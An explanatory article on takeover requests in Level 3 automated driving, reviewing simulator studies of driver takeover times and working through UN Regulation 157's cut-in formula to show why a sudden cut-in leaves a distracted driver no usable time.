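# Time-Critical and Non-Time-Critical Takeovers in Automated Driving, and Why a Sudden Cut-In Leaves No Time Budget

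## What a takeover is and how situations are sorted by the time available

In automated driving, a takeover is the transfer of control of a moving car from its automation to the human driver. Takeovers are needed because most automated cars can drive themselves only under certain conditions, such as on a motorway in fair weather. When the car reaches the limit of those conditions or a part fails, the driver, who may have been reading for the past half hour, has to take control. The automation signals this with a takeover request, which can be a tone, a spoken message, a light or a vibration in the seat.

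*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of how long a person needs to take over, 116 of them from 2015 or later. The situations in such studies leave very different amounts of time. A motorway exit is on the map, so the car can announce it well ahead. A broken-down vehicle may come within range of the sensors six or seven seconds before the car would hit it. A cut-in, in which a driver in the next lane pulls into the gap directly ahead, may leave two seconds or less. Researchers sort such cases by the time available and usually put the last two under one heading, "time-critical". This leads to mistakes, because a distracted person can often take over in time to deal with the broken-down vehicle but almost never with the cut-in.

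### Who has to act at each level

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is the usual reference for levels of automation, which run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The level depends on the role that a system's design gives the person, not on what the person actually does. For example, someone who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is negligent but is still the driver. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter here, and the easiest way to tell them apart is by who must act when something goes wrong.

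At Level 2, the automation steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over immediately. According to ISO's two-part technical report *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020), a Level 2 system may switch itself off as soon as it issues a takeover request. It may also fail to detect an object and issue no request, so the driver has to notice the hazard and step in unprompted. In one ISO example, a car follows invalid lane markings through roadworks until the driver sees the error and overrides the steering.

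At Level 3 the driver has to act only after the system requests it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, explains that the person does not have to watch the road or supervise the system while it is on, but must always be available to resume driving. Drivers can therefore read but not sleep. They also cannot leave the driver's seat, which ISO lists among the things commonly seen as unacceptable at this level. After the request, a Level 3 system continues to drive for "at least several seconds", according to a note in the 2016 edition of SAE International's taxonomy. If the driver still does not respond, the system may carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre, which is a controlled stop, perhaps in its own lane.

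At Level 4, nobody in the car needs to respond. The automation has to bring the vehicle to a safe state by itself, and SAE International gives the example of a complete power failure. A Level 4 car may still offer control to a person inside, but its safety cannot depend on that person accepting.

Takeovers with a distracted driver are mainly a Level 3 problem, because Level 3 lets the driver look away but still relies on them to take back control.

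### One takeover, second by second

In *Determination of Takeover Time Budget Based on Analysis of Driver Behavior*, Tanshi and Söffker (2022) had 70 people in a driving simulator read or proofread text on a touchscreen beside the steering wheel. In one scenario, the car travels at 130 km/h in the right-hand lane of a motorway, and a stationary vehicle blocks the lane. The takeover request sounds 7 seconds before the car would reach the vehicle, when it is about 250 metres away.

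Those 7 seconds are the time budget, which is the time from the takeover request until the car, at its present speed, reaches the hazard or the limit of its automation. This is a projection that holds only if nobody brakes or steers in the meantime.

The driver then hears the signal, works out what it means, looks up, chooses between braking and steering, moves hands and feet to the controls, and acts, with some of these steps overlapping. Zhang and colleagues list four moments that experimenters commonly record: the first movement of the gaze, the eyes reaching the road, the hands reaching the wheel, and the first intervention. The takeover time runs from the request to the first intervention, which is the first deliberate steering or braking input. Many experimenters record this input when the steering wheel has turned by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has travelled more than 10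 per cent of its range.

Studies differ on when takeover time ends. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and found that researchers use the phrase "start of manual driving" in two ways. Some mean readiness, such as putting hands back on the wheel or pressing a button, while others mean the first conscious input. Liang and colleagues adopt the second definition for good reason. Earlier experiments found that the time to physical readiness hardly changes from one scenario to another, perhaps because people grab the wheel more or less by reflex. Easy and hard takeovers differ mostly in the thinking they require, and a time measured only to physical readiness misses much of it. Two studies can therefore report different takeover times for the same behaviour, depending on the definition they use.

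The first input does not avoid the stationary vehicle. It only begins the avoidance: the driver has yet to check the next lane and move over, or to brake from 130 km/h. Tanshi and Söffker (2024), in *A quantitative model of takeover request time budget for conditionally automated driving*, insist on this point, because many studies treat a short takeover time as a success in itself. The time left for the manoeuvre is the takeover buffer:

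time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

If the driver first steers 3 seconds after the request, 4 seconds of buffer remain, or roughly 145 metres. The buffer tends to be longer than the takeover time. Liang and colleagues took the time budgets that various experimenters had recommended and subtracted the corresponding takeover times, which averaged 2.65 seconds. The remaining buffers averaged 6 seconds. They also report an experiment comparing buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, in which 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions within a preset rate. These are simulator figures for particular scenarios, and the right buffer surely varies with speed and traffic.

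In *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, Li, Xuan and Li (2023) followed drivers beyond the avoidance manoeuvre, until they had returned to the original lane and switched the automation back on, because they reasoned that a fright may affect driving for some time after the danger has passed.

Two further quantities describe the hazard. Closing speed is the speed of the car minus the speed of the vehicle ahead. For a stationary obstacle it equals the car's own speed. In another of Tanshi and Söffker's scenarios the vehicle ahead moves at 50 km/h and the car at 130, so the closing speed is 80 km/h, or 22 metres per second. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed:

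time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

With a gap of 156 metres closing at about 22 metres per second, the time to collision is 7 seconds. When the hazard is a vehicle in the same lane, the time budget is the time to collision at the moment of the takeover request. In other situations the two can differ. A motorway exit has a time budget but no time to collision, because there is nothing to hit. Two cars at exactly the same speed have no time to collision, however close they are, because the gap never closes.

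### How researchers sort takeovers

The most common classification sorts takeovers into three levels of urgency. Urgency is low if no collision is expected or if one is at least 15 seconds away. It is medium if the time budget is between 8 and 15 seconds, or if doing nothing could lead to a collision or would disturb other road users, as when the car drifts towards an occupied lane. It is high if a collision would follow within 8 seconds. Liang and colleagues use these levels and credit them to Zhang and colleagues, who adapted them from *Testing Scenarios for Human Factors Research in Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (Gold, Naujoks and colleagues, 2017).

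Gold and colleagues wanted to help experimenters choose test scenarios, and they kept four properties apart: urgency, predictability, criticality (how dangerous the situation is) and the complexity of the driver's response. Zhang and colleagues needed a single code for 520 experimental conditions, so their urgency bands combine available time with danger. A motorway exit that the car announces 10 seconds ahead counts as low urgency because nothing threatens a collision, although 10 seconds would otherwise put it in the middle band. The high band also includes laboratory tasks in which participants were simply told to react as fast as possible. These choices are acceptable in a statistical code, but 8 seconds is a coding boundary, not a measured limit of human ability, and Zhang and colleagues warn against using their analysis to decide what time budget is safe.

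Li and colleagues use a simpler scheme with two classes. In non-emergency takeovers, the car enters an area unsuited to automation and the driver has plenty of time. In emergency takeovers, traffic becomes too complex or the detection system fails, and the driver has to act within a limited time. Karimi, Hassani Barbin and colleagues similarly distinguish ordinary merging and diverging manoeuvres from critical collision situations.

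The third distinction is between planned and unplanned events. A planned event is in the car's data beforehand, typically in its map. An unplanned event, such as a sudden downpour, missing lane markings or a fallen load, comes up during the drive. UN Regulation 157, which governs Level 3 lane-keeping systems, uses this distinction. An unplanned event is not necessarily urgent, since a car may detect worsening weather long before it has to hand over control.

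Here is how three concrete cases fare under each scheme.

| Scheme | Motorway exit, request 10 s ahead | Stationary vehicle, request 7 s ahead | Cut-in, collision in 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency bands (Zhang and colleagues) | Low | High | High |
| Emergency or non-emergency (Li and colleagues) | Non-emergency | Emergency | Emergency |
| Planned or unplanned | Planned | Unplanned | Unplanned |

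All three schemes separate the exit from the other two cases, and none separates the stationary vehicle from the cut-in.

### Seven seconds and two seconds

This matters because the top band holds 295 of the 520 conditions that Zhang and colleagues coded. The band also has no lower limit, so a request made 7 seconds before a hazard gets the same label as one made 1 second before.

Experimenters typically use "time-critical" for the longer kind, where the request comes about 5 to 8 seconds ahead. Liang and colleagues name 7 seconds as a common choice for distracted drivers, though experimenters have often used 3 and 4 seconds as well. Seven seconds is not comfortable, and some researchers think it is too short for real traffic. But it is enough for a hurried handover that includes the whole sequence described on the previous pages, in which the driver looks up, takes the wheel, makes a first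 input and has a few seconds left to steer around the obstacle.

When a collision is 2 seconds away instead of 7, the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds is longer than the time available. The car reaches the hazard before the typical driver has taken effective control. A better signal or a better-trained driver would have to save several seconds, not a few tenths, to leave room for a manoeuvre. With 7 seconds, the system designer can look for ways to help the driver, but with 2 seconds the driver is, for practical purposes, not available.

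Time budgets of 3 or 4 seconds lie on the border between time-critical and non-time-critical takeovers, and results from them need careful reading. Li and colleagues tested 40 drivers with budgets of 3 and 5 seconds. When a run ended in a collision, they stopped it and deleted its data. Their figures for 3 seconds therefore describe only runs in which the driver avoided a collision. This is reasonable for a study of steering behaviour, but the figures are not evidence that 3 seconds is enough.

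Few researchers explicitly separate time-critical from non-time-critical takeovers, but Tanshi and Söffker come close. They suggest that a system able to estimate how much time a driver needs could also judge in advance whether the available time is enough or whether the system must add a measure such as automatic emergency braking.

Li and colleagues report that Wu, in an earlier experiment, rated a vehicle cutting into the lane "semi-urgent" and an obstacle ahead "urgent". That rating is right for many cut-ins, though it seems at odds with the table above. If a car moves in 30 metres ahead at the same speed, the closing speed is zero and the automation need only slow slightly to restore a safe gap. If the car is 15 metres per second slower, the same gap closes in 2 seconds. The cut-ins discussed here are the sharp ones, which combine a small gap with a high closing speed.

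### A collision warning is not a takeover request

Many ordinary cars sound an alarm when they are about to hit something, often only a second or two beforehand. If an alarm that late makes sense, why wouldn't a takeover request at the same moment?

A collision warning and a takeover request can use the same tone, but they are meant for people in different roles. A collision warning is for a driver who should already be watching the road and has a foot near the pedals and some idea of the surrounding traffic. It only has to redirect the driver's attention, and if it comes too late, the driver is no worse off than without it. SAE International leaves warning systems outside its levels of driving automation because they neither do any of the driving nor change the driver's role. A takeover request at Level 3 is for someone who may have been reading, as Level 3 permits, and it changes that person's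 role from passenger to driver.

The research literature blurs the difference somewhat. Zhang and colleagues measure takeover time from either a request or a critical event on the road. Of their 520 conditions, 62 involve Level 2 automation, where the driver has to monitor anyway, and in 34 the car gave no request. A short takeover time may therefore come from a driver who was watching the road all along, and should not be expected from one who was reading.

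Even when a takeover request comes late, the automated driving system still has a duty to avoid or soften a crash, which SAE International counts among its functions at Levels 3 to 5. As noted earlier, a Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds after a request. If a sharp cut-in triggers a request 2 seconds before impact, the automation is therefore still driving when the cars collide.

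## Simulator experiments: how long drivers need and what a short time budget costs

Most takeover experiments put an obstacle in the road. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) left out the obstacle to measure how long drivers take to resume control when nothing is about to go wrong, as at a planned motorway exit. Researchers had largely neglected this case. In at least 16 of the 25 earlier papers they reviewed, the takeover request came just before a critical event.

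### Taking over with no danger ahead

The 26 participants, aged 20 to 52, sat in a Jaguar facing projection screens while the car drove itself at 70 mph along a three-lane motorway in moderate traffic. On one drive they monitored the automation, and on another they read *National Geographic*. Every 30 to 45 seconds, an icon and a synthetic voice prompted them to resume control or, if they were driving, to hand it back. According to Eriksson's (2017) doctoral thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, participants were told to do as the voice asked only once they felt safe doing so, and waiting had no consequences.

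The median takeover time was 4.57 seconds for drivers who had been monitoring and 6.06 seconds for drivers who had been reading. Individual times ranged from under 2 seconds to almost 26. The longest came from a driver who had been monitoring, and the slowest reader took 21 seconds.

These times reflect how quickly drivers chose to take over more than how quickly they could have. Putting down a magazine accounts for part of the readers' delay, and Eriksson suspects some of them also waited until they had turned their attention to driving. The figures are also not quite comparable with those from other experiments. Participants could take control by pressing a button on a tablet in the centre console, so some of the times may end with a button press rather than a first steering or braking input. Each person also took over about a dozen times per drive, far more practice than a real driver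 would get.

The spread in response times is still the most useful result. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton urges designers to allow for the full range of response times, not just the mean or median. In the same statement, Eriksson warns against using lead times from emergency experiments for non-urgent takeovers. With 7 seconds' notice, he argues, drivers may swerve, change lanes abruptly or brake harshly. That is acceptable to avoid a crash, but it needlessly endangers surrounding traffic when the driver is only heading for an exit.

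### Five seconds against seven

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) studied urgent takeovers in *Take over!*. They put 32 BMW employees in the company's motion-based simulator, and the automation drove them at up to 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. The experimenters told them that the system was flawless and gave them a visual search task on a tablet. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved into the middle lane, revealing a crash in the right-hand lane. At the same moment, a tone and an icon signalled the driver to take over. Half of the participants had 5 seconds before reaching the crash (167 metres at 120 km/h), and the other half had 7 seconds (233 metres). The middle lane was free, so drivers could either stop or steer round the crash. Another 17 people drove the same route by hand and got no warning.

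Gold and colleagues excluded four drivers from the automated group because their attention had already been on the scenery, and four from the manual group because of simulator sickness and technical faults. That left 28 people in the automated group and 13 in the manual group.

| Average result | 5 s time budget | 7 s time budget |
|---|---|---|
| First braking input, automated group | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
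| First steering input, automated group | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration, automated group | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration, manual group | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

Peak acceleration here combines braking and cornering, so it measures how close the tyres came to their limit. The drivers with 5 seconds acted sooner but braked more often, which Gold and colleagues interpret as a way of gaining time to decide. Three of the 15 were overwhelmed and made needless full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both automated groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so either group could have hit a car in the blind spot.

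The evidence that 7 seconds is better than 5 is weaker than these figures suggest, because the difference in peak acceleration between the two automated groups was not statistically significant and the spread within each group was large. The evidence for a difference between manual and automated driving is much stronger. Drivers returning from the tablet with 7 seconds accelerated about twice as hard as manual drivers with only 5, even though they had more time left after their first input. The two extra seconds did not make up for the awareness of surrounding traffic that manual drivers already had.

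Seven seconds has nevertheless become a customary budget. Eriksson cites the experiment by Gold and colleagues as showing that drivers need at least 7 seconds' warning, and he thinks it inspired later researchers to use similar timings. But Gold and colleagues concluded that the effects of automation were still visible at 7 seconds. On that reading, 7 seconds is the longest budget they tried, and drivers still performed poorly with it. Gaspar's study of Level 3 driving at low speed gives some independent support for a similar figure, as it found more successful takeovers with windows of about 7 to 7.5 seconds.

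### Why drivers respond faster when they have less time

With 26 or 28 participants, a few unusual people can shift a result. The studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled are less exposed to that problem, with 4,556 participants in all. Mean takeover times in their 520 conditions averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The extremes come from very different tasks. Near the lower end, people took 0.87 seconds to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign. The highest mean comes from an experiment by Politis and colleagues, in which drivers saw a one-minute countdown and used about a third of it.

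The more urgent the situation, the faster people took over. The average was 3.95 seconds in the low-urgency band, 3.03 in the medium band and 2.25 in the high band. Those averages come from different studies, which also differed in other ways. Comparisons within a study, where the experimenter changed one thing and held the rest constant, are better evidence of cause:

| Condition compared with its counterpart | Average change in takeover time |
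|---|---|
| A longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| A task on a handheld device instead of none in the hands | +1.33 s |
| A visual task with the hands free instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert | +1.19 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| A request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
| A sound or vibration instead of a purely visual signal | −1.41 s |

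The rows on closed eyes, anticipated requests and types of signal each rest on five studies or fewer.

Holding a device delays a driver far more than looking at one. In a separate experiment, Zhang found that moving the arms from the task to the wheel took longer than noticing the signal and working out what it meant. This is compatible with the earlier finding that physical readiness takes about the same time in every scenario, because the time it takes to grab the wheel depends little on the traffic but a good deal on what the driver is holding.

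To explain why people take over more slowly when they have a longer time budget, Zhang and colleagues draw on a distinction that the Finnish traffic psychologist Heikki Summala made for ordinary braking, between what drivers are able to do and what they are motivated to do. People who have time check the mirrors and adjust their seat before they take over. The same idea may explain why Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people around seventy. If most takeover times reflect motivation, slower reflexes would not necessarily lengthen them.

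Drivers respond faster when they have less time, but the available figures offer little support for the idea that they can speed up enough to cope with a 2-second cut-in. Liang and colleagues tabulate a 2024 experiment in which Wu and colleagues gave drivers 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds at 60 km/h. The mean takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds. Shortening the budget from 7 to 3 seconds made drivers only 0.9 seconds faster. The other 3.1 seconds came out of the takeover buffer, which shrank to less than a second. In Gold's experiment, where the groups' budgets differed by 2 seconds, drivers with less time responded about 0.8 seconds faster and had about 1.2 seconds less to steer or brake.

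Evidence for time budgets of 3 seconds or less is scarce and conflicting. Eriksson's review gives a mean takeover time of 1.14 seconds for 3-second budgets, but of the five papers he lists at that budget, only the one by Zeeb and colleagues reported a takeover time. They detected the response from the acceleration of the steering wheel instead of the usual 2 degrees of turn. By Eriksson's account, Payre and colleagues gave their drivers 2 seconds and recorded a mean takeover time of 4.3 seconds, so the average response came more than 2 seconds after the time budget had run out.

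### The slow drivers decide the crashes

A mean takeover time describes a typical driver, but the drivers who hit the obstacle are the slower ones. Takeover times have a minimum, since perceiving a signal and moving a foot takes time, but they have no maximum, so most values cluster at the low end with a long tail to the right.

Körber and colleagues, whose 2016 results Liang and colleagues also tabulate, gave drivers 7 seconds to take over at 120 km/h. Young drivers holding a phone conversation in dense traffic took 3.66 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.24 seconds, which left an average of 3.3 seconds for the manoeuvre. If individual times follow a log-normal distribution, a skewed shape with a long tail of slow times that Eriksson also assumed for his data, one driver in 20 would need about 6 seconds, leaving 1 second to get round the obstacle. One in 100 would need about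 7.5 seconds and would reach the obstacle before doing anything. These percentages are rough estimates from a small group and could well be off, but takeover times very likely have a long tail, so a budget that looks comfortable on average can still be too short for some drivers.

Engineers usually design for the middle 90 per cent of people, from the 5th percentile woman to the 95th percentile man. Eriksson mentions this custom as a better guide than the median, which it is. But it suits seats and pedals more than takeovers, because a driver outside the range has a collision rather than an uncomfortable seat. If a system issues thousands of urgent requests a day, a time budget that is too short for one driver in 20 causes crashes daily. Zhang and colleagues note that accidents may come from takeover times beyond the 99.999th percentile, for example when a driver has fallen asleep.

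Published figures also understate how long the slowest drivers take. Experimenters usually leave out participants who never respond, so the mean excludes the worst cases. In an experiment with an obstacle, the time budget also limits the takeover times that can be recorded. If the car reaches the obstacle after 3 seconds, a driver who needs 5 seconds cannot record a 5-second takeover. Some of the faster responses seen under short budgets may therefore be an artefact of this limit.

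Averages can also mislead when comparing designs. In *Modeling Drivers’ Takeover from Conditional Automation*, Dinparastdjadid (2020) used simulator data with time budgets of 3, 6 and 9 seconds, two levels of visual demand and different types of event. These conditions shifted the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles of takeover time by different amounts. A new warning sound could therefore lower the mean by helping drivers who were already quick, while leaving the slowest as slow as before.

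### What a fast response costs

Dinparastdjadid describes a takeover as a trade between speed and accuracy, because drivers who respond at once have less time to find out what is around them. Zhang and colleagues point out that short takeover times in their data occur mostly in urgent situations, so a short time may be a sign of danger and should not be read as a sign of safety.

It is hard to define a good takeover. Many researchers measure the strongest deceleration and count gentler braking as better. Others measure the shortest time to collision during the manoeuvre and count a larger value as better. Radlmayr and colleagues objected to this measure because drivers often achieve a large value by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable and unnatural. The same hard braking can therefore score badly in one study and well in another.

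Doubek, Loosveld and colleagues (2020), in *Takeover Quality*, avoided this problem by programming a trajectory planner, software that computes the best path and speed for a given situation, and comparing each driver with it. Twenty-five people in a motion simulator had to change lanes to avoid roadworks, with time budgets of 5, 7 and 20 seconds and with low or medium traffic. The drivers braked, accelerated and steered considerably harder than the planner did, especially when the budget was short.

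In medium traffic, the planner slowed moderately, let a vehicle in the left lane pass and then changed lanes. Many participants changed lanes without slowing down at all, and the vehicle in the left lane had to make an emergency stop. Judged only by their own deceleration, these drivers did very well, but they endangered another road user. The right amount of braking therefore depends on the situation, and a driver needs some time to judge it.

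A rough manoeuvre can still succeed, so rougher driving under a short budget does not necessarily mean more collisions. For *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (2018), Gold, Happee and Bengler fitted statistical models to 753 simulator takeovers and tested them on 729 more from five other experiments. The models predicted takeover time, time to collision and the probability of a crash accurately, but braking only moderately well. The time budget, traffic density and the number of takeovers a driver had already done strongly influenced performance, while the task the driver had been doing, the lane and the driver's age explained only a little. Liang and colleagues cite two further experiments, by Wan and Wu and by Yin and Pan, in which longer budgets led to steadier driving and fewer accidents.

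The driver's task played a small role in the models, while handheld devices had a large effect in the meta-analysis. These findings can both be true because the models are based on six similar experiments, all with two crashed vehicles blocking the lane, whereas the meta-analysis covers 129 studies.

### Can a time budget be too long?

Liang and colleagues propose that the outcome of a takeover, including both safety and the driver's experience, follows an inverted U. It is poor when the time budget is shorter than the takeover time, improves as the buffer grows, peaks, and then declines moderately. The decline could come from drivers finding an early request inefficient, responding late because nothing seems to be happening, or taking the request for a false alarm and ignoring it. The last of these is the main concern, because a driver who has learned to ignore requests might also ignore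 an urgent one.

Experiments provide plenty of data on the rising half of this curve but rather little on the falling half. Liang and colleagues describe the relationship as qualitative and have not fitted it to measurements. They take the point about false alarms from Huang and Pitts, whose experiment, according to the same review, compared budgets of 4 and 7 seconds and so could not have tested long ones. Wan and Wu tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and settled on 10 as both safe and efficient. Yin and Pan, however, reported that elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15, and the people who let 20 seconds of a one-minute countdown pass still had 40 seconds left. A late response is a problem only if the driver puts it off until the buffer is nearly gone, and none of these experiments shows that happening often.

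Liang and colleagues list 11 experiments whose recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. They attribute the variation to differences between drivers and scenarios, the lack of agreed measures of success, and the influence of speed. These explanations are plausible, but the recommendations also largely reflect where testing stopped. In eight of the 11 experiments, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, and two of those eight tested only one budget. The recommendations are therefore better read as minimums than as optimums. Seven of the 11 teams tested a budget below 5 seconds, and none of them recommended it.

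Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, tested budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds in rural and urban settings, with drivers typing text or searching for items on a screen when the request came. They suggest longer budgets for harmless takeovers in complex surroundings, which fits the findings above, and shorter ones for hazardous events in simple surroundings. The shorter budgets are not a reason to delay a request about an obstacle the system has already detected. Other researchers are testing budgets that adapt to the individual driver, as in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025).

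### What a simulator cannot show

Nearly all of these figures come from simulators. Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Simulator quality seems to matter less than one might expect, because Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in takeover time between desktop simulators and those with a moving platform. The more serious problems come from the experimental situation, which is the same in cheap and expensive simulators.

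People in an experiment know that something will happen. Gold's participants had practised with the takeover signal a few minutes beforehand, and Eriksson's heard a request every 30 to 45 seconds. In 92 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis, the same people experienced more than one condition. A second takeover is about a second faster than the first, and an anticipated one is about half a second faster than a surprise, so these designs probably make drivers look faster than they would be after an uneventful hour on the motorway. The first takeover is the relevant one for a car that requests a takeover perhaps once a month.

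The absence of danger may bias results in the opposite direction, because people who know they can't get hurt have less reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues mention this as a reason why real takeovers could be faster than simulated ones. The main evidence that they are faster is hard to interpret, because the test drivers who averaged 1.14 seconds on public roads were there to watch the automation. Nobody knows how far the two errors cancel out, so the direction of an effect, for instance that handheld devices slow people down, is more reliable than its size in seconds. Eriksson's comparison of simulator and road supports this limited kind of validity.

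The choice of participants also limits how widely the results apply. Gold's participants were carmaker employees, with a mean age of 27.6 years. Universities tend to recruit students, and companies with better simulators tend to recruit middle-aged drivers. Zhang and colleagues recommend including people over 80. Age is probably a smaller problem than the volunteers' condition, because it made little difference in the existing comparisons. Volunteers arrive rested and sober and know they are being watched, so the experiments include few of the drivers who would take longest to respond, such as those who have dozed off or taken a strong antihistamine.

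Finally, the experimenter decides when the hazard appears. In Gold's simulator, the crash always came into view exactly 5 or 7 seconds ahead, and the takeover request sounded at that instant. On a road, the time budget depends on the sensors' range and on what other drivers do, and a driver in the next lane may cut in with less than 7 seconds left.

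## The arithmetic of a cut-in

School mechanics is enough to work out how little time a cut-in leaves. A self-driving car is travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway when a van doing 80 km/h moves into the gap ahead from the next lane. The closing speed is 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second. The car only has to slow to 80 km/h, but it must do so before it reaches the van.

Suppose the van keeps its speed, and look at the car from the van's rear window. The car approaches at the closing speed *v*. At first nothing changes, because whoever is in control, computer or person, takes some time to respond. During this delay *t* the car uses up *v* × *t* metres of the gap. Then it brakes at a constant rate *a*. The closing speed falls evenly from *v* to zero, so it averages *v*/2 over a braking time of *v*/*a* seconds, and the car uses up another *v*²/(2*a*) metres. Braking therefore prevents the collision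 only if

gap ≥ *v* × *t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

Dividing by *v* turns this into a time to collision:

time to collision ≥ *t* + *v*/(2*a*)

The delay counts in full, but only half the braking time does, because the gap shrinks more slowly as the two speeds converge. At the limit, the bumpers touch just as the speeds match, so a sensible system would leave a few metres more.

### The limit in UN Regulation 157

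The same sum appears in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the rules for Level 3 lane-keeping systems. An approved system must avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in if the time to collision is greater than

*v*/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The 6 m/s² is the minimum braking that any such car should achieve, about 60 per cent of the acceleration of gravity (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022, *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*). The 0.35 seconds cover perceiving the danger and building up braking force. For the van, the first term is 0.93 seconds and the total is 1.28 seconds. At this closing speed, that is a gap of 14 metres, or about three car lengths.

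The time to collision is measured when the van's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. The system must avoid the collision only if the van's sideways movement was also visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that moment, which gives the automation time to establish that the van is changing lanes. Vehicles wander within their lanes, and a car that braked hard at every wobble would endanger the traffic behind it. At a sideways speed of 1 m/s, the van covers 0.72 metres in 0.72 seconds, so its movement has to be visible from the point where the tyre is still 0.42 metres short of the marking. In all, the system has at least 1.07 seconds between the first visible movement and full braking. If the movement is visible for less than 0.72 seconds, because the van swerves too quickly or emerges from behind a lorry, the system no longer has a duty to avoid the collision, but it must still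 do what it can to reduce the danger.

These figures were partly negotiated. The terms of the formula were still unsettled in February 2020, when a UN working party discussed Germany's *ALKS* (2020), a paper on the reasons for the cut-in requirements.

The formula is a minimum standard, and a good system should do better. Alms, Couéraud and Wagner (2024), in *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO*, ran the regulation's cut-in scenario in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. Over a grid of cut-ins at 70 to 130 km/h, a car that followed the regulation's formula crashed in about 21 per cent of cases, and a car with SUMO's built-in behaviour in about 10 per cent. The comparison favours the second car, which responds the instant another vehicle begins to change lanes, and the percentages come from test cases, not real traffic. Still, the gap shows how much a system can gain by starting to brake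 before the other vehicle's tyre is 0.3 metres over the line.

### How much room a driver needs

The formula also applies to a human driver if *t* is the takeover time. The calculation assumes that the driver brakes at 6 m/s² from the first touch of the pedal. This is generous, since even the careful driver modelled in the regulation needs 0.6 seconds to reach full braking.

A driver who takes over in 2.72 seconds, the average in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, needs a time to collision of 3.65 seconds, or a gap of 41 metres. A driver who takes 5 seconds needs 5.9 seconds, or 66 metres. Five seconds is not especially slow, since unhurried drivers who were reading took a median of about 6 seconds in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment. Under the regulation, a driver has at least 10 seconds to answer a takeover request before the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre. To leave a 10-second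 time budget, the van would have to pull in 111 metres ahead, which few people would call a cut-in.

The average driver needs 2.37 seconds more than the automation at every closing speed, because the braking term is the same for both. In metres, the difference grows with the closing speed:

| Closing speed | Gap the automation needs | Gap needed with a 2.72 s takeover time | Gap needed with a 5 s takeover time |
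|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 5 m | 18 m | 30 m |
| 40 km/h | 14 m | 41 m | 66 m |
| 60 km/h | 29 m | 68 m | 106 m |
| 80 km/h | 49 m | 102 m | 152 m |

The automation can brake in time for a cut-in at a gap between the first two values in each row, but the average driver, returning to driving after reading a book, cannot. At a closing speed of 40 km/h, these gaps range from 14 to 41 metres.

### A cut-in at 25 metres

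If the van is 25 metres ahead, near the middle of that band, the time to collision is 2.25 seconds. The gap shrinks by 3.9 metres during the automation's 0.35-second delay, leaving 21.1 metres in which it can match the van's speed by braking at 2.9 m/s². That is less than half the deceleration assumed in the formula. Braking at 3.8 m/s² would leave a 5-metre gap. Neither would count as an emergency manoeuvre under the regulation, which requires a braking demand of more than 5 m/s².

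Now suppose the automation sounds a takeover request as the van comes over and leaves the braking to the driver. The car reaches the van after 2.25 seconds, still travelling 40 km/h faster than it, and the average driver's first input would come almost half a second after the impact. People respond faster in urgent situations, but the average that Zhang and colleagues found for their high-urgency band is also 2.25 seconds, so such a driver would touch the brake just as the car hit the van.

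Requesting a takeover earlier has limited benefit. A request at the first visible sideways movement, 0.72 seconds before the van's tyre reaches the reference point, would give the driver 2.97 seconds. The average driver could brake for a quarter of a second, which would reduce the closing speed of 11.1 m/s by 1.5 m/s. If the van drifted across slowly enough for the movement to be visible for 2 seconds, an average driver might just brake in time, but a slower one would not. The system would also have to request a takeover whenever a neighbouring vehicle drifted towards the line, and most of those requests would be false alarms.

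A real Level 3 system would keep driving after the request, so the driver's delay would not by itself cause a crash. If the automation brakes at 6 m/s², it matches the van's speed 2.2 seconds after the cut-in, with 11 metres still between them. The emergency therefore ends half a second before the average driver responds. If the automation brakes only as hard as it must to avoid a crash, at 2.9 m/s², a driver who takes control after 2.72 seconds has a gap of 3 metres that is still closing at 4.2 m/s. If the driver then lifts off the brake for 0.7 seconds, the car hits the van. A takeover request is no use here even as a backup, and it may bring the driver in at the worst moment.

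### When the sum comes out differently

If a vehicle cuts in at the car's own speed or faster, the gap does not shrink, so there is no time to collision to calculate and the driver does not need to take over. If the van moved in 25 metres ahead at 120 km/h, the car would be only 0.75 seconds behind it, which is too close but not an emergency. The regulation's formula therefore applies only to vehicles slower than the car.

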